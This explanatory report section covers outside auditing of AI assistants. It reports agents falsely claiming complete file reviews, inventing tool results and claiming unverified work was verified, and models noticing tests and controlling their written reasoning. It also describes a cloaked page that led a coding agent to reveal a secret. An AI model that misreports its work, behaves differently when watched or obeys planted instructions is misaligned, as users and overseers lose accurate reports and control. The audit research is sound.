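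The details on each card determine which problems the user can catch. For the traveller's ticket, Irshad and colleagues' card would show 180 euros going to the airline, whether the fare was Light or flexible. Kodathala and colleagues' card would also show the type of fare if the order contained it. Neither card would show the refund rule, because the rule is a consequence of the purchase, not part of the agent's instruction. AP2 can show the rule if the airline adds it to the checkout it signs.

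Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their card does not help when an agent summarises a page incorrectly. A traveller who wrongly believes that Light tickets are refundable could read an accurate card for a Light ticket and approve it.

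## Auditing assistants from outside

A user sees one answer and usually has neither the time nor the tools to check it. An auditor can ask an assistant thousands of questions, download its sources again, and plant test documents with known content. The auditor can also compare the assistant's account of its actions with the records of the services it used. The failure rates measured this way are useful only if the tests resemble ordinary use, and if the assistant and the websites it reads treat the auditor like any other user.

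### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an assistant misreports its source in a share *p* of its answers. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean answers. If one of the 300 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and if two fail, to about 2.1%.

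The bound applies to the average over all the sampled questions. If only 15 of the 300 were about refunds, the failure rate for refunds could still be as high as 18%. Asking 30 questions ten times each also produces 300 answers, but if the assistant tends to get the same questions wrong every time, they may provide little more evidence than 30 answers to different questions, with a bound near 10%.

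Outside auditors can't easily sample users' questions at random because only the provider has a full list of them. The fixed questions in the broadcasters' news audit make the assistants easy to compare but are not a random sample of what users ask. Donated conversations, like those Amani and colleagues used, come closer to a random sample, although people who donate may differ from those who don't.

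### When the assistant recognises the test

A provider that recognised an auditor's account, network address or published questions could answer them with a better model. If it recognises a share *r* of the *n* test questions and answers those perfectly, only the other (1 − *r*)*n* answers reflect ordinary service. If it recognises 90% of 300 questions, that leaves 30, which raises the bound from 1% to 10%. The auditor doesn't know *r*, so it is sensible to use ordinary accounts, write new questions for each audit and spread them over several weeks.

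The model itself may also notice that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

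These figures count awareness of being tested only when the model writes it down. Astra is also much better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning contains, so a run in which it doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that it believed the task was real. An audit through the ordinary product, with questions a traveller might ask, probably gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested than a simulated office or a staged hacking exercise.

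### Test documents

An auditor can write a page, publish it at an address that nobody else knows and ask the assistant about it. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built such a website to study how AI agents browse. Each visitor got a separate copy at an address containing ten random characters, and requests for any other address got an error. The server's log therefore linked every request to a known visitor.

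With the same design, an auditor could see whether and when the assistant opened the page and exactly what it received, which the citation studies could not establish.

Test pages are especially useful for checking balance. The auditor could publish two copies of an airline's terms, identical except that one has "Light fares are excluded" in its seventh paragraph. An assistant that tells a Light customer the same thing in both cases has either missed the exception or left it out.

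The auditor must also check that a competent reader would find the exception. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, where they planted faults in sets of files. Before the main test, they confirmed that a model reported each fault when shown only the relevant files and stopped reporting it once they removed the fault.

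A new page on an unknown website rarely appears in search results, so the auditor normally has to give the assistant the address. The test then shows how the assistant treats a page it has opened, but not whether it would have picked the right page.

### Agents that misreport their own work

If the test website sells imaginary tickets, its log also records what the agent ordered. The auditor can compare the agent's claim, "I have booked a flexible ticket", with the form the server received. Most of the evidence so far comes from coding and research agents, because their software keeps a record of every tool call.

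Smyth and colleagues gave agents running on 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each set of files was small enough for the model to take in at once. They asked the agents what they had reviewed and compared the answers with the tool records. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The table gives the share of all runs for six of the models.

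| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not disclose a gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

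Gemini refused three of the five jobs, so its row covers 40 runs instead of 100. Grok made few explicit false claims but was the most likely to leave a gap undisclosed, so the ranking depends on how seriously an auditor treats undisclosed gaps. A targeted search can be a good way to review code, so skipping files is not dishonest in itself. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. A user who believed the claim would therefore have been wrong about both the extent and the quality of the review.

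Agents can also invent what a tool returned. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made a model call a tool that always returned an unusable result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, answered dishonestly in 14.1% of 688 cases. It either presented a value the tool had not supplied or refused for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent policy.

The dishonesty rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its own failure. It was zero when the tool returned an error and 45.3% when the tool returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out. The second figure includes answers that only repeated the unusable text, which a user would probably notice, so convincing inventions may be rarer.

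Adding one instruction that made the model state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. For the traveller, the dangerous case is a fare lookup that returns "ok" with an empty fee field. An auditor can create this case with a test service, and toolmakers can prevent it by returning an error instead.

The software around the model matters as well. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) covers 13 mostly older models and reports invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer. Proprietary models produced 469 such runs in which no tool call took place, and in 462 of them the model had written its tool request and its final answer together. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. Changing the interface raised the share of runs in which one model called tools from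 61% to 93.5%. An auditor should therefore test the finished product, since results for the bare model may not apply to it.

Research agents have a similar problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected.

AI companies now measure false reports by their models themselves, and some of their figures have improved. OpenAI estimated from simulated ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The system card that gives this estimate also describes a case in which Sol edited a research draft to say an equation had been computed and verified, although Sol knew it had not done so.

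Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 misled the user in 40% of their file-review runs. Both figures can be right because the tests measured different tasks, but a customer who had seen only the 4.6% would expect far more honest reports than the file reviews produced. Newer models are also not always more honest, since Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

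### Pages that change with the visitor

An auditor who downloads a source again may get a different page from the one the assistant read, because the page has been updated, the site varies it by the visitor's country or loyalty status, or the site uses cloaking.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated cloaking aimed at AI agents. He built a page of technical documentation that looked normal to people but showed agents a version requesting a secret value. A coding agent revealed the secret with each of the three models he tried. He tested only one page and one coding tool, and newer models resist planted instructions better. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks. That resistance would not help the traveller if the agents' version omitted the 40 euro fee, because a false refund rule contains no instruction to resist.

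Websites can also use cloaking defensively. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), some respond to unauthorised copying by serving misleading content to bots they detect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of 1.2 billion web addresses, lists cloaking among the ways publishers may interfere with agents. An honest assistant could therefore receive false text meant for someone else.

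Cloaking requires the website to recognise agents, which is currently easy under test conditions. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria compared seven browsing agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts on a test website. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another almost without error. A classifier that used only technical details of the browser made many more mistakes. Both classifiers were trained and tested on the same versions of the agents, so updates could make the agents harder to recognise. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) already tests agents that disguise their browsers and generate humanlike mouse and keyboard activity.

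Websites can identify many retrieval tools by the names and network addresses their makers publish. Some agents also sign their requests under a new scheme called Web Bot Auth. This openness lets a website admit trustworthy agents, but it also makes cloaking very easy. Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their technical details to blend in with human visitors. It would be better if only auditors disguised themselves, since they need to do so only for occasional checks, and assistants kept identifying themselves honestly.

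### Comparing copies of a page

The most direct check is to request the page several times as an agent and several times as an ordinary visitor, from the same country and with the same login status. Suppose all five agent visits return terms without the fee, and all five ordinary visits return terms with it. If the airline showed everyone one of the two versions at random, with equal probability, a split this clean would occur only about once in 500 audits (2 × 0.5¹⁰). The auditor should alternate agent and ordinary visits so that a page update halfway through doesn't look like cloaking.

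Fetching the page from several countries helps find regional differences. It won't expose cloaking aimed at agents if every request looks human or comes from a data centre the website treats as a source of bots. The auditor should also compare the refund clause rather than the whole page, since adverts and dates differ between visits.

Archived copies help auditors check answers about pages that have since changed. If a public web archive saved the airline's terms on Monday, an auditor can compare them with the assistant's answer from the same day. But an archive saves pages on its own schedule and without logging in, and a website can recognise its software as a bot. Even if the archived copy matches what the assistant received, the airline may still have shown people something else.

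### Public logs

Certificate Transparency addresses a similar problem for web certificates. Certificate authorities enter the certificates they issue in public logs, and major browsers reject certificates without evidence of an entry. An airline can therefore search the logs for certificates that someone obtained in its name. Each log is a Merkle tree, so a short proof can show that an entry is in the log, and another can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

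An airline could log every version of its refund terms in the same way, and assistants could refuse any version not in the log. The airline would then have to make public any version it intended only for agents. This would work well for general terms, but not for prices that change with every visit, and airlines would have to agree to take part.

Alternatively, the assistant's provider could log the hash of each page it receives, with the address and time. The provider could not later substitute another copy, and auditors could see when one address had produced different pages. Proving that a page came from the airline would still require a web proof or a signature. The log could also reveal what users are reading. Hiding each entry behind a random value would prevent that, but outsiders could then compare entries only after the provider revealed them.

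A log of answers could also make random sampling possible. Each day the provider would publish the hash of every answer in the log, and the auditor would pick 300 entries at random only after that. The provider would have to produce the matching answers, with the users' permission, and could no longer prepare for particular questions. To stop the provider from leaving out bad answers, users' devices could keep receipts and check that their answers were in the log. If 1% were missing, checking 300 randomly chosen receipts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing answer.

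### Hashes of sources that change

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record for each claim an agent makes. The record classifies the claim as a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation. For a citation, it contains the source's address, the exact words the agent relied on, the time of retrieval and a hash of the source as retrieved. A checker later downloads the source and marks the claim as verified, rejected or unverifiable.

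The checker must reject a citation if the new download has a different hash. This is reasonable for a numbered policy document that never changes, but too strict for most web pages, where a new advert can change the hash. If a page has a 5% chance of changing each day, only about 21% of citations would still pass after 30 days, even if every refund clause stayed the same.

Storing a copy of the page with the hash would avoid this, because the checker could look for the quotation in the copy. Hashing only the refund terms would also help. In either case, someone has to vouch for the original copy, because Kadaboina's design does not stop a dishonest party from inventing content at an address it controls.

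Kadaboina tested the design's rules exhaustively in a formal model and found no violations in 38,563 possible states. That is good evidence that the rules are consistent, for example that no claim reaches the user without a check. The model does not cover whether an agent's summary is accurate.

### Certificates for data sources

Bondar's draft, mentioned earlier, proposes certifying the organisations that provide data, without judging what they say. A root authority would approve authorities for particular fields, such as medicine or law. These would investigate each source before giving it a certificate, which would normally last no more than a year. The certificate would state the field in which the source has standing, so a weather service's certificate would not cover medical advice.

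All of an agent's requests would go through a separate program, which would check each source's certificate and signature and withhold any response that fails. The program would log the exact request and response, so the record would remain even if the web page later changed. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, but whoever runs the program could still rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash. Bondar therefore recommends regularly recording the latest hash in an outside public log.

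The scheme has a loophole if an agent can write to the sources it reads. The agent could post a guess to a certified database, then read it back with a valid signature. Bondar's remedies include giving agents read-only access and ignoring the certificate for data that the same agent wrote.

Bondar defines four levels of protection, from none to full verification. Medical decisions and financial trading would need the highest level, but general information would need only a record of the source, with signatures optional. A question about refund terms would probably count as general information. Cloaking would remain possible at every level, since the request includes the agent's identity and the airline could sign a special version for agents. Widespread use seems distant, because the draft expired in September 2026 and the scheme needs new authorities and cooperation from the sources.

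### Who can run these audits

Anyone can question a public assistant and check its links. Smyth and colleagues could also record every tool call, because the coding agents ran in an environment the researchers controlled. When an assistant runs on its provider's servers, the provider has the full record of the pages and tool results, and an outsider sees only what the provider chooses to show.

Some outside organisations get limited special access to a model before its release. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on a high-capacity connection for two of them. It found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated settings where other models generated the tool results. Both organisations looked mainly for sabotage, deception and unauthorised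 attacks, and did not measure whether Astra accurately relayed ordinary web pages. Measuring that would require a different test and, ideally, the provider's own retrieval records.

Legal duties to keep such records exist mainly in regulated fields. Kadaboina argues that regulators increasingly demand a record of each important decision that an auditor can check again. The rules he cites are narrower than this suggests:

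- US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit.
- US health organisations must be able to examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data.
- New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary.
- US banking guidance asks for documents that explain how a model works, which is different from a record of each answer.

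Kadaboina acknowledges that it is unsettled whether records like his would satisfy any of these rules. None of the rules would require a general-purpose assistant to keep its copy of an airline's page or show it to a traveller. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and an assistant that buys plane tickets is unlikely to count as one.

A lawsuit can sometimes force disclosure. Kadaboina points to a US case against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, in which the court allowed age-discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Plaintiffs in such a case can demand the supplier's records, but only those it kept. A company that buys an assistant for its staff has a simpler option. It can require the provider by contract to store every page and tool result for a fixed period and give them to an independent auditor on request.
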